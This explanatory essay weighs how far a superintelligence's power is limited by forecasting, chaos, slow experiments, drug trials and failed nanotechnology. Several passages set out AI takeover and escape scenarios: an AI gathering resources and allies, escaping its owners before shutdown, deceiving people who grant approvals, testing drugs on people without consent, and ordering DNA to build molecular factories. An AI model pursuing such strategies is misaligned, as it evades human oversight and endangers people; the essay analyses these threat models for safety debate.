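Nobody has equations for a society from which to calculate λ, so the evidence has to come from how well people and machines forecast. An early large test was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). Researchers gave 160 teams thousands of facts on each of about 4,000 American families, covering the years from a child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as the child's school marks and whether the family had been evicted.

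The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school marks and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts about each family. The machine-learning methods are now old, and the surveys may not have measured the most important factors. Still, very different methods applied to the same data produced similarly poor predictions.

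AI has since become much better at forecasting public events. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on topics such as economic data and conflicts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

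*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems have kept improving. The Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professionals and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the best AI team by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 points in summer 2026, a lead that could be due to chance. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means the AI team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

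Humans still took the top four individual places in that tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

AI forecasters matched the best humans too recently for anyone to tell how much better prediction can get. If they keep improving at this rate, the ceiling is well above the best humans, but it is probably close if they level off. Some evidence suggests a low ceiling. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) finds that none of ForecastBench's forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they had been given. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*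 compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions, using forecasts from 2022 that could be checked by mid-2025. The two groups were equally accurate overall, so specialist knowledge gave no visible advantage. But market prices already combine what many people know, and 38 questions are too few to reveal a small difference.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner took one course of action rather than another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They are hard to score because nobody can observe the results of the actions not taken.

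### Do long-range plans gain from more intelligence?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman applied these limits to AI takeover in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They argued that processing more information helps less as the planning horizon lengthens. A better thinker can work out more of the consequences of an action, but over several years, unforeseeable events outweigh most of them. They therefore expected AI to far surpass people at tasks with short horizons, such as writing a program, but to have a much smaller advantage in long-term strategy. People could also use AI tools for the short-term tasks, which would reduce AI's advantage further.

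As evidence, they pointed out that the leaders of companies and countries are not generally the most intelligent people. This is weak support, because leaders can hire cleverer advisers, and the differences among humans may be small compared with the difference between humans and a superintelligence.

The argument about horizons is stronger, but it applies mainly to plans that someone must fix in advance. A small advantage in short-term decisions can add up. If an AI and another investor started with the same amount, and the AI's investments grew 1% more each week, they would be worth about 177 times as much as the other investor's after ten years, without the AI ever having to forecast more than a week ahead. In practice, rivals would copy its methods and large trades would move prices against it, but neither obstacle is a limit on long-range prediction.

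### Correcting course instead of predicting

A limit on prediction need not limit power equally, mainly because of feedback. A pinball player who could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended path could keep it bouncing between the disks indefinitely. The error would grow to about half a millimetre by the next bounce, and another nudge would remove most of it. To predict a hundred bounces without touching the ball, the player would need a starting error about 10^70 times smaller than the tolerated error.

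Heninger notes that pinball experts catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps that bring it back, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. A company does much the same when it keeps cash in reserve, because the money will be useful in most of the futures it can't predict. An AI could similarly acquire computers, savings and allies before it knew what it would need them for.

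Chaos can make a system easier to steer, because a small push can have a large effect. In the 1980s, NASA sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet by using small amounts of leftover fuel and several passes by the moon. The engineers could do this because they knew the spacecraft's position and the relevant forces very accurately. A push is useful only if its effect is larger than the uncertainty about where the system was already heading. A butterfly flapping its wings might set off a hurricane, but choosing the right flap would require knowing about all the other disturbances of that size, including every other butterfly.

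Unlike the moon, people can also react to being predicted. A government that chooses its inspection dates at random prevents an AI from forecasting them even a short time ahead, much as a player of matching pennies can become unpredictable by tossing the coin. Feedback takes time too. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person can react sooner, but it must still wait years to find out how a ten-year policy worked.

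Barak and Edelman are probably right that no AI could write a detailed ten-year script for taking over the world and then follow it. That offers limited reassurance, because an AI with a broad aim, such as controlling most of the world's chip factories, could revise its plan every day. A ceiling on prediction protects people more when a single mistake would ruin the AI's plan. If its owners would shut it down after one failed attempt to escape, it would have to predict their response correctly the first time. But it might need to predict only a few hours ahead, and greater intelligence could still help a great deal over that period.

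## Experiments, data and building time as limits

A planner that corrects its course after every step has to wait each time to see the result. The case for near-omnipotence assumes that a good enough mind could skip most of this waiting because it would need few experiments, little new data and little building time. Yudkowsky made a well-known argument for part of this assumption in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

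### The alien message

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as clever as Einstein are common. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and astronomers realise that each change could be one bit of a message. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. The bits form a grid, like a frame of video, and people spend the next ten years studying it. Another frame follows every ten years. By the fifth, physicists can predict almost exactly what the frame will contain before it arrives, although the frames show a universe with five dimensions of space.

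The senders turn out to be slow and not very intelligent aliens, whose computer is apparently simulating the Earth. The humans persuade them to grant internet access, then trick one of them into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans in the story are in the position of a superintelligence locked inside a computer.

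Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

But the humans in the story escape partly by reading the aliens' physics papers and learning from the aliens' experiments, and they need alien laboratories to make their first molecules. The story suggests that a superintelligence would need much less evidence than people do, but it gives weaker support to the idea that a superintelligence would need almost none.

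### The best possible learner

Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Picking out one of 1,024 equally likely theories therefore takes at least ten yes-or-no answers. The limit is generous because even a small webcam picture, 640 pixels by 480, contains about 7.4 million bits before compression, and a physicist could write down the basic laws of physics in far fewer.

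Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, describes a learner that uses its data about as well as possible. It treats every computer program as a theory of where the data come from. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler theories count for more. The learner discards programs whose output disagrees with the data. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that predict 0 with the total for those that predict 1, and chooses the bit with the larger total.

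Suppose that the data really come from a program K bits long. That program starts with a weight of 2^−K, and the learner never discards it. All the weights together start at no more than 1, and each wrong prediction removes at least half of what remains. After m mistakes, at most 2^−m is left. Since this must still include the true program,

2^−m ≥ 2^−K, and therefore m ≤ K.

If a 10,000-bit program generated the data, the learner would make at most 10,000 wrong predictions, however long it watched. But the program has to include the starting conditions as well as the laws. The laws might take a few thousand bits, but they don't determine which proteins a human liver makes, so the learner would have to find that out by observation.

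The agent AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds decisions to this. For each plan, it calculates the reward that every surviving program predicts, averages these predictions using the programs' weights, and starts on the plan with the highest average. Genewein and colleagues treat this kind of "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. AIXI would sometimes run experiments too, because ruling out wrong programs can lead to more reward later.

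No computer can run either of them. The learner has to know what each program would output to tell which ones survive, and some programs run for a very long time without printing anything. Turing's halting theorem means that no general method can tell whether such a program will ever print the next bit. Cutting every program off after a fixed time would avoid this problem, but there would still be too many programs to run. A 1,000-bit program contains less data than a full-length text message, yet there are about 10^301 programs of that length, and even Lloyd's ultimate laptop could have run only a tiny fraction of them since the Big Bang.

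A real superintelligence would therefore have to examine a tiny selection of theories and hope that one of them was good. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its data efficiently. He objects to assuming that because a limit exists, it must be near the human level.

### Many theories fit the same apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal took up the apple example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) and concluded that it could not. The main reason is that too many theories predict the same few frames. Bayes's rule gives the odds between theories A and B after seeing some data:

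odds after = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict exactly the same pixels, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, however long anyone thinks about the video.

Newton's theory would be only one of many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen mass about 10^25 times larger than anything in the picture, so a learner that favours simple theories might rank it below the others.

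Filming two apples would not help much. Two 100-gram apples hung half a metre apart would attract each other with a gravitational force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times as much. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in 1798, he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

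Choosing Einstein's theory over Newton's takes even finer measurements. Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the sun bends passing starlight by about half a thousandth of a degree. Neither effect shows up in a video of an apple. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's article came from computer-graphics projects whose code contained neither theory of gravity.

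This argument is convincing if Yudkowsky meant that the superintelligence would believe general relativity, as titotal reads him. But he wrote only that it would consider the theory, which is more plausible. The spaceship explanation supports this weaker claim, because Einstein's path to general relativity began with the observation that someone in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A brilliant mathematician who had seen only a falling apple might get from there to Einstein's equations, but would have no good reason to pick them over the alternatives.

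As titotal acknowledges, a real AI would also have far more data than three frames of video, because it could read the results of several centuries of experiments. How much it could do without new experiments depends on how many discoveries people have missed in the existing data.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Many discoveries could probably have been made years earlier than they were. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also points out that the same few researchers often make several of biology's biggest discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.

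Amodei borrows from economics the idea of "marginal returns", the extra output from a little more of one input. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly limit the returns to intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people reply at their own pace;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where existing accelerators can't decide between rival theories;
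- complexity and chaos;
- human constraints, such as laws and habits;
- the laws of physics.

He expects most of these limits to loosen over time. For example, an AI could develop cell tests to replace slow animal tests, or speed up the construction of a better particle accelerator. He guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

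However fast a researcher thinks, a project can't finish sooner than its experiments. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with six spent thinking and six spent running six one-month experiments one after another. Instant thinking would only halve the total, just as automating half of a researcher's tasks would. But a better thinker might also choose better experiments. If two were enough, the project would take two months. If those two could run at the same time, it would take one month, a twelfth of the original time, and only shorter experiments could reduce it further.

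In *Intelligence saturation*, which draws on work with the labour economist Ioana Marinescu, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording makes an economic argument that adding intelligence to a fixed stock of machines and materials eventually achieves very little. He compares the economy to a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because arms move only so fast. He thinks intelligence and physical inputs are complements, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. New medicines, for instance, require trials on patients, whose number grows slowly.

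How much extra intelligence raises output when the physical input is fixed depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is below 1 when inputs are hard to swap and above 1 when they are easy to swap. The table uses the standard formula for two equally important inputs, with the physical input fixed and output starting at 1.

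| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the intelligence | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 |

The first row gives the same limit as the project with instant thinking. In the other rows, output has no ceiling, so intelligence need not saturate even if the two inputs are complements in a loose sense. Kording says that everything in the model depends on how well physical and intellectual output can replace each other, and that nobody is measuring this. The correct value could also change over time. One of Kording's readers objected that a shortage of intelligence may be the main limit on robots, in which case smarter AI would increase the physical inputs too.

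### A simulated search for discoveries

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tried to quantify how much intelligence helps research. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates a searcher who tests hypotheses one at a time. Some tests lead to progress and open up further hypotheses, but most achieve nothing. The simulation represents intelligence as the probability b that the searcher picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. Every test takes the same time, regardless of the searcher's intelligence.

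If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that a searcher picks one is b + (1 − b)r. A smarter searcher, with intelligence b₁, therefore finds the next productive hypothesis faster than a searcher with intelligence b₂ by a factor of

(b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) ÷ (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r).

For b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1, this is 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive and 8.3 if one in a hundred is. It cannot exceed b₁ ÷ b₂, which is 9.

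Luuk ran each of six scenarios 100 times at five levels of intelligence. A "superintelligent" searcher, with b = 0.9, competed with searchers whose b was 9, 100 or 1,000 times lower. In the scenarios with approvals, some important hypotheses also required a long wait for permission.

| Scenario | Time for the superintelligent searcher | Speed-up over a searcher 9 times less intelligent | 100 times less | 1,000 times less |
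|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 12.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Most knowledge in place, many useless hypotheses | 13.1 | 7.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 |
| Digital research | 10.5 | 8.6 | 54.5 | 77.2 |
| Digital research with approvals | 51.5 | 2.8 | 14.2 | 18.0 |
| Physical research | 979 | 8.9 | 55.4 | 82.4 |
| Physical research with approvals | 1,846 | 5.5 | 31.8 | 42.8 |

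The ninefold gap in intelligence gave a speed-up of 8.9 in physical research, close to the theoretical limit for that gap. The larger gaps fell well short of their limits, and a thousandfold gap never gave a speed-up above 82.4.

Much of that shortfall comes from how small the simulated world was. In the digital and physical scenarios, at most 990 hypotheses were left to test, and no searcher tested one twice. Even a searcher who chose almost at random therefore had to finish within 990 tests. The superintelligent searcher needed about ten, so it could hardly have been more than 100 times faster. Real research has many more possibilities to test. Luuk cites an estimate of 10^33 possible drug-like molecules, too many to search at random.

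Superior intelligence sped up physical research about as much as digital research, but the superintelligent searcher took 979 units of time in physical research, compared with 10.5 in digital research, mainly because each physical test took 100 times as long. Even a perfect searcher needed 902 units for the physical research. A superintelligence could be far ahead of human scientists and still take years to finish something that requires many slow tests in a row.

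Approvals also slowed the best searcher most. In digital research, they made the superintelligent searcher take 4.9 times as long, but the searcher with a ninth of its intelligence took only 1.6 times as long because it was already spending most of its time on useless tests. The simulation assumes that nobody can get around an approval, but a real AI might do so by deceiving the person who grants it.

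### Better experiments, simulation and parallel work

Luuk acknowledges that the simulation keeps the length of a test fixed, but that better instruments could make later tests much faster. A superintelligence might also design tests that settle more than one question. If exactly one of 1,000 chemicals in a mixture causes a reaction, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Testing half the remaining chemicals together each time takes only ten, the fewest that can guarantee finding the right one, because each yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information. Not every problem can be split like this, but people probably miss many chances to do it.

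Simulation can replace some experiments altogether. Physicists know the laws that govern ordinary matter well enough that a computer could in principle work out what a drug does to a body. But a human body has about 7 × 10^27 atoms, and simulations of moving atoms usually need about 10^15 steps per second of simulated time. At 1,000 operations per atom per step, the million or so chips that a gigawatt can power would take more than 10^17 years to simulate one second. An AI would have to use shortcuts. An excellent one is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had found in laboratories.

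Amodei thinks that researchers could work on many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology at the same time. Luuk replies that parallel work gets more experiments done but often can't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last. Parallel work can shorten some chains, but only by running many more tests. Suppose a design involves five successive choices with ten options each, and testing an option takes a month. Testing all ten options for one choice at a time takes five months and 50 tests. Testing every combination at once takes one month and 100,000 tests. An AI that could rule out most of the combinations in advance would need fewer tests, but it would still need the laboratories to run the rest.

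A superintelligence might also act on a theory before anyone had confirmed it. Luuk argues that physicists' 1964 prediction of the Higgs boson became knowledge only when they detected the particle in 2012, but people can use an idea without that much certainty. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without first testing the complete weapon, because the bomb's designers trusted their calculations and their measurements of the material. They still had to wait for the uranium, which took enormous factories and tens of thousands of workers more than two years to produce.

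These estimates may also assume too little intelligence. Amodei has in mind millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. His tenfold speed-up is a guess about what a much larger number of brilliant biologists would achieve, and a mind far beyond any of them might see in existing data what they would need ten more years of experiments to find. Nobody can rule this out, even with Luuk's simulation, because the most intelligent searcher it can represent is one that always picks the best available hypothesis. More intelligence could reduce the number of experiments in a chain, perhaps to one or two, but it would do less to shorten each experiment.

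### The timetable of an AI-found drug

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company's paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from searching for a protein to target to having a drug candidate. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), this stage traditionally takes two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years. The company says it now makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

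Tests on people have taken longer. The first small safety trials were complete 30 months after the search began, according to the medical journal AJMC. In the next trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group, but each group had fewer than 20 people. A larger trial will give 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient. Even if all 320 had started that day, the last measurements would not come until September 2027. Designing the drug instantly would have saved at most another 18 months and would not have shortened the 52-week trial.

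A superintelligence might design a drug effective enough to need a much smaller trial. Amodei argues that most trials are slow because the drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16 ÷ d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while one ten times as effective needs about four. A dramatic benefit may also be obvious within weeks. Amodei notes that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

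Trials still need many patients to detect rare side effects and a long time to detect delayed ones, and showing that a treatment for ageing works might take decades. Amodei hopes for reliable early signs of ageing that would allow faster trials, but researchers would first have to establish that those signs predict what happens later.

Some of the delay also exists only because people require approval and consent. An AI that didn't care about patients could skip the months spent on approvals and finding volunteers by ignoring regulators and testing drugs on people without their consent. But it would still have to wait a year to see the effects of taking a drug for a year, unless it could predict them from earlier measurements.

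## Whether a superintelligence would seem magical

Even a superintelligence that had to wait for its experiments might do things that looked like magic. The comparison usually goes back to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law (1973) is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". The law describes how a technology looks to someone who doesn't know how it works, not how much it can do. A mobile phone would have amazed people in 1026, but its owner could not have called anyone, because there were no masts or other phones.

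### The air conditioner in the Middle Ages

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in some area if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but not in the wider world, where the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the pieces. An uncontainable agent need not be cleverer than people. It might surprise them only because it searches among options that they find hard to think about.

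Strong uncontainability also requires that the agent know facts that people don't, and use them to make plans that people would not expect to work even after seeing the plans. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house could understand a scheme for running river water over nearby surfaces, but would not understand a drawing of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, would not expect cold air to come out.

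The medieval householder, though, fails only to predict what the machine will do. Anyone who switched it on would feel the cold air within minutes. The drawing alone would also have been nearly useless in 1026, when nobody could make the motor, the sealed pipes or the electricity. A visitor from our time who knew all the physics would still have needed years to produce the metals and tools.

"Magic" can therefore mean three quite different things.

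1. Surprising feats look impossible but are plain once somebody explains them.
2. Teachable feats rest on facts that people don't know but could learn.
3. Incomprehensible feats depend on something that no human could follow, however patient the teacher.

An air conditioner is a teachable feat for a medieval householder and an incomprehensible one for a chimpanzee.

### Surprising feats

Some people already do things that look impossible. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* describes Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken. In one video he recognises Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky and Jordan from its pavement, and names countries after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second. Readers of the essay pointed out that the video shows only his best guesses and that he credits his skill largely to practice.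 Another of its examples is the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, whose business kept running while he was in prison. This looks less like genius given that his brother ran the business and associates brought him suitcases of cash for bribes.

AI produced a purer case in October 2026. Much of the internet's security uses digital signatures based on elliptic curves, and the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of these curves in 2000. Each came from a "seed" number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, so some people suspected the agency of choosing seeds that gave curves it could break. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best account of the seeds' origin came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who recalled scrambling a joke message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs tried to find the phrase.

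Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the phrase, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from a phrase. Somebody had started the generator from the computer's clock, taken its output 20 bytes at a time, and kept going until a block gave a valid curve. The seed of the popular curve P-256 is the 1,842nd block from a generator started at 01:52:34, Greenwich time, on 16 August 1997.

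The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had organised a bounty for the answer, wrote his own program to check it. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, also works out what the answer means for the suspected backdoor. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 usable curves after each, it would have had

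63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2^30

choices. The technique that sceptics had worried about needed about 2^70, a trillion times as many. One detail still puzzles Valsorda, which is that about half the valid seeds from these starting times never appeared in the standard.

A competent programmer who had thought of the clock could have tested the idea without any new mathematics. The searchers lost years because they trusted a false memory. The case is therefore little evidence that AI has powers beyond human understanding. But it is good evidence that simple answers can go unnoticed for decades, and a superintelligence might find thousands of them.

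Practical conflicts offer many such options. Besides bribery, Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists drugging a chess opponent and switching pieces while nobody is looking. A player who lost this way would immediately understand what had happened, but too late to save the game.

### Teachable feats

People can sometimes learn from a machine that outperforms them. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, extracted chess ideas from the program AlphaZero that did not appear in human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the ideas, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Even players of that strength had found AlphaZero's best moves partly mysterious, but they came to understand some of what had puzzled them by studying examples.

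Being able to learn something helps only if there is time to learn it. A medieval scholar could perhaps have grasped the gas laws in a week and electric motors in a year or two. But if a superintelligence based a plan on a hundred unfamiliar facts and carried it out in a month, its opponents would benefit little from being able to understand it eventually. They would also depend on that AI, or another one, to teach them. They could catch some lies by experiment, as the householder could by switching on the machine, but testing a dangerous plan by letting it run would be unsafe.

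### Has anyone seen an incomprehensible feat?

Computer proofs are the best candidates for results that no person could check by reading. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that however someone colours the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, there must be three numbers of the same colour for which a² + b² = c². The proof filled 200 terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 250,000 years to read that much text.

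Mathematicians can accept such a proof without following it. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step obeys a fixed set of rules, and the core program that applies them is small enough for experts to inspect. People still have to read the theorem itself, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is no use. They can then be almost certain that the theorem is true, even if the proof seems like magic to them. Most of what a superintelligence might do, such as planning how to end a war, can't be checked this way because no such set of rules exists for it.

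The colouring proof is too long for a human, but no single step in it is hard. Cutting an explanation of the air conditioner into smaller pieces, however, wouldn't help a chimpanzee understand it. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion to Yudkowsky's page, asks whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them. It sets aside the trivial sense in which a person with enough paper could follow anything, by working through the superintelligence's program by hand, one instruction at a time. At the end, the person would understand its plan no better than before.

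In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert suspects that there is a great deal we could never grasp. He calls human language "horribly limited" and infers that human thought is too, even with language to help it. He may be right, but it is hard to think of an established result that experts could not learn in pieces. The closest example may be neural networks. Nobody can write down the full rule by which AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, though people can check its predictions in the laboratory. No superintelligence exists yet, so the lack of a clear example is only weak evidence that no such result will ever appear.

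### From "not impossible" to "achievable": molecular nanotechnology

Writers who expect a superintelligence to seem magical often have in mind "molecular assemblers", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986. These devices would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in precise positions, and could build almost anything, including more assemblers. In Yudkowsky's version of the takeover story, an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets back proteins that assemble into a crude molecular factory, and uses the factory to build better ones out of diamond-like material.

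Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought that molecular assemblers were physically impossible. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces an exchange of letters between him and Drexler. Smalley had raised two problems. Controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to hold them would also be made of atoms, which would make them too fat to fit in the space. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom might not come off. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, already do precise chemistry without them.

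Smalley then argued that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said they would work like ordinary factories, with conveyors and positioning arms, and that machines a million times smaller could run a million times faster. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the list of products that would work reliably must be very short.

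Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water, as Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial* notes, citing almost two decades of research. But his mistake doesn't show that Drexler's design would work, because that design depended on mechanical positioning, not dry enzymes. Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but not that machines made of diamond can, or that one device could make nearly everything.

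The Nanofactory Collaboration worked toward a factory, perhaps small enough for a desk, that would turn a simple raw material such as natural gas into diamond-like products with atomic precision. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) reviews how far it got. The group's first goal was to use a tiny tool to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. In simulations, pulling the tool away tended to pull the carbon off again. A tool tipped with germanium failed in four out of five attempts, and one tipped with silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool worked every time in more advanced simulations, which titotal found hard to believe.

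The group's one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few blurry images of the surface. Without a sharp image, nobody could tell whether the atoms had landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and managed to operate a mechanical switch with the tip of the instrument. The collaboration seems to have ended by the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond.

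Early forecasts for molecular nanotechnology were optimistic. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that it would arrive by 2010, and Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected it to be helping overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. titotal thinks it would take at least 60 years at the present pace, if it ever works, and adds that "not proven to be impossible" does not mean "inevitable".

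Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied that the relevant question is whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years, whatever the pace of human research. This is a fair correction, because ten months of work by one small team is weak evidence of what a million brilliant researchers could do. He also gave perhaps an 80% chance that a self-copying diamond-like factory is possible at all. But even if a working design exists, an AI would need a way to build it starting from today's instruments, with each tool good enough to make the next, and would need to find that way before somebody stopped the work. Moriarty's team had trouble preparing tips and surfaces, a problem theorists had hardly considered. A superintelligence might foresee more of these problems, but the failed experiments give no reason to think it would foresee them all.

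### Can an appeal to unknown powers be wrong?

Kokotajlo added that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably find a better way to take over. Replies like this frustrate critics, who suspect that no evidence could count against the claim. In the discussion of titotal's review, a reader compared this way of arguing to that of a passenger who insists that the ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger could still be right, but should be a little less confident. Another reader objected that the real prediction was sabotage, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do.

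Bayes's rule shows how much the example should matter. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a superintelligence would or would not have some way to defeat humanity, and that if it had one, there is a 30% chance that nanotechnology would be among the ways that worked. On learning that nanotechnology doesn't work, that person should lower the 50% to

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

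If the 30% had been 2%, the answer would be 49.5%. The failure of nanotechnology should therefore barely change the confidence of people who always thought of it as one possibility among hundreds, but it should matter more to people who offered it for years as their clearest example. If someone's confidence would survive the failure of every method anyone could name, it isn't based on evidence about methods.

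The best argument that a superintelligence might have powers we can't foresee comes from history. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth, but they could not have listed what the twentieth century would be able to do. *Strong uncontainability* therefore asks why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Even experts misjudge their own subject. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", nine years before Fermi's reactor was running.

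But greater knowledge has also shown some ambitions to be impossible. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold with chemicals, and inventors kept designing machines that would run forever without fuel. Someone in 1026 could have correctly predicted that future people would have astonishing powers, but would have been wrong to conclude that they could make gold in a crucible. The historical argument supports expecting surprises from a superintelligence, but it gives very little support to any particular surprise, and none to the claim that a superintelligence could achieve every physically possible outcome.

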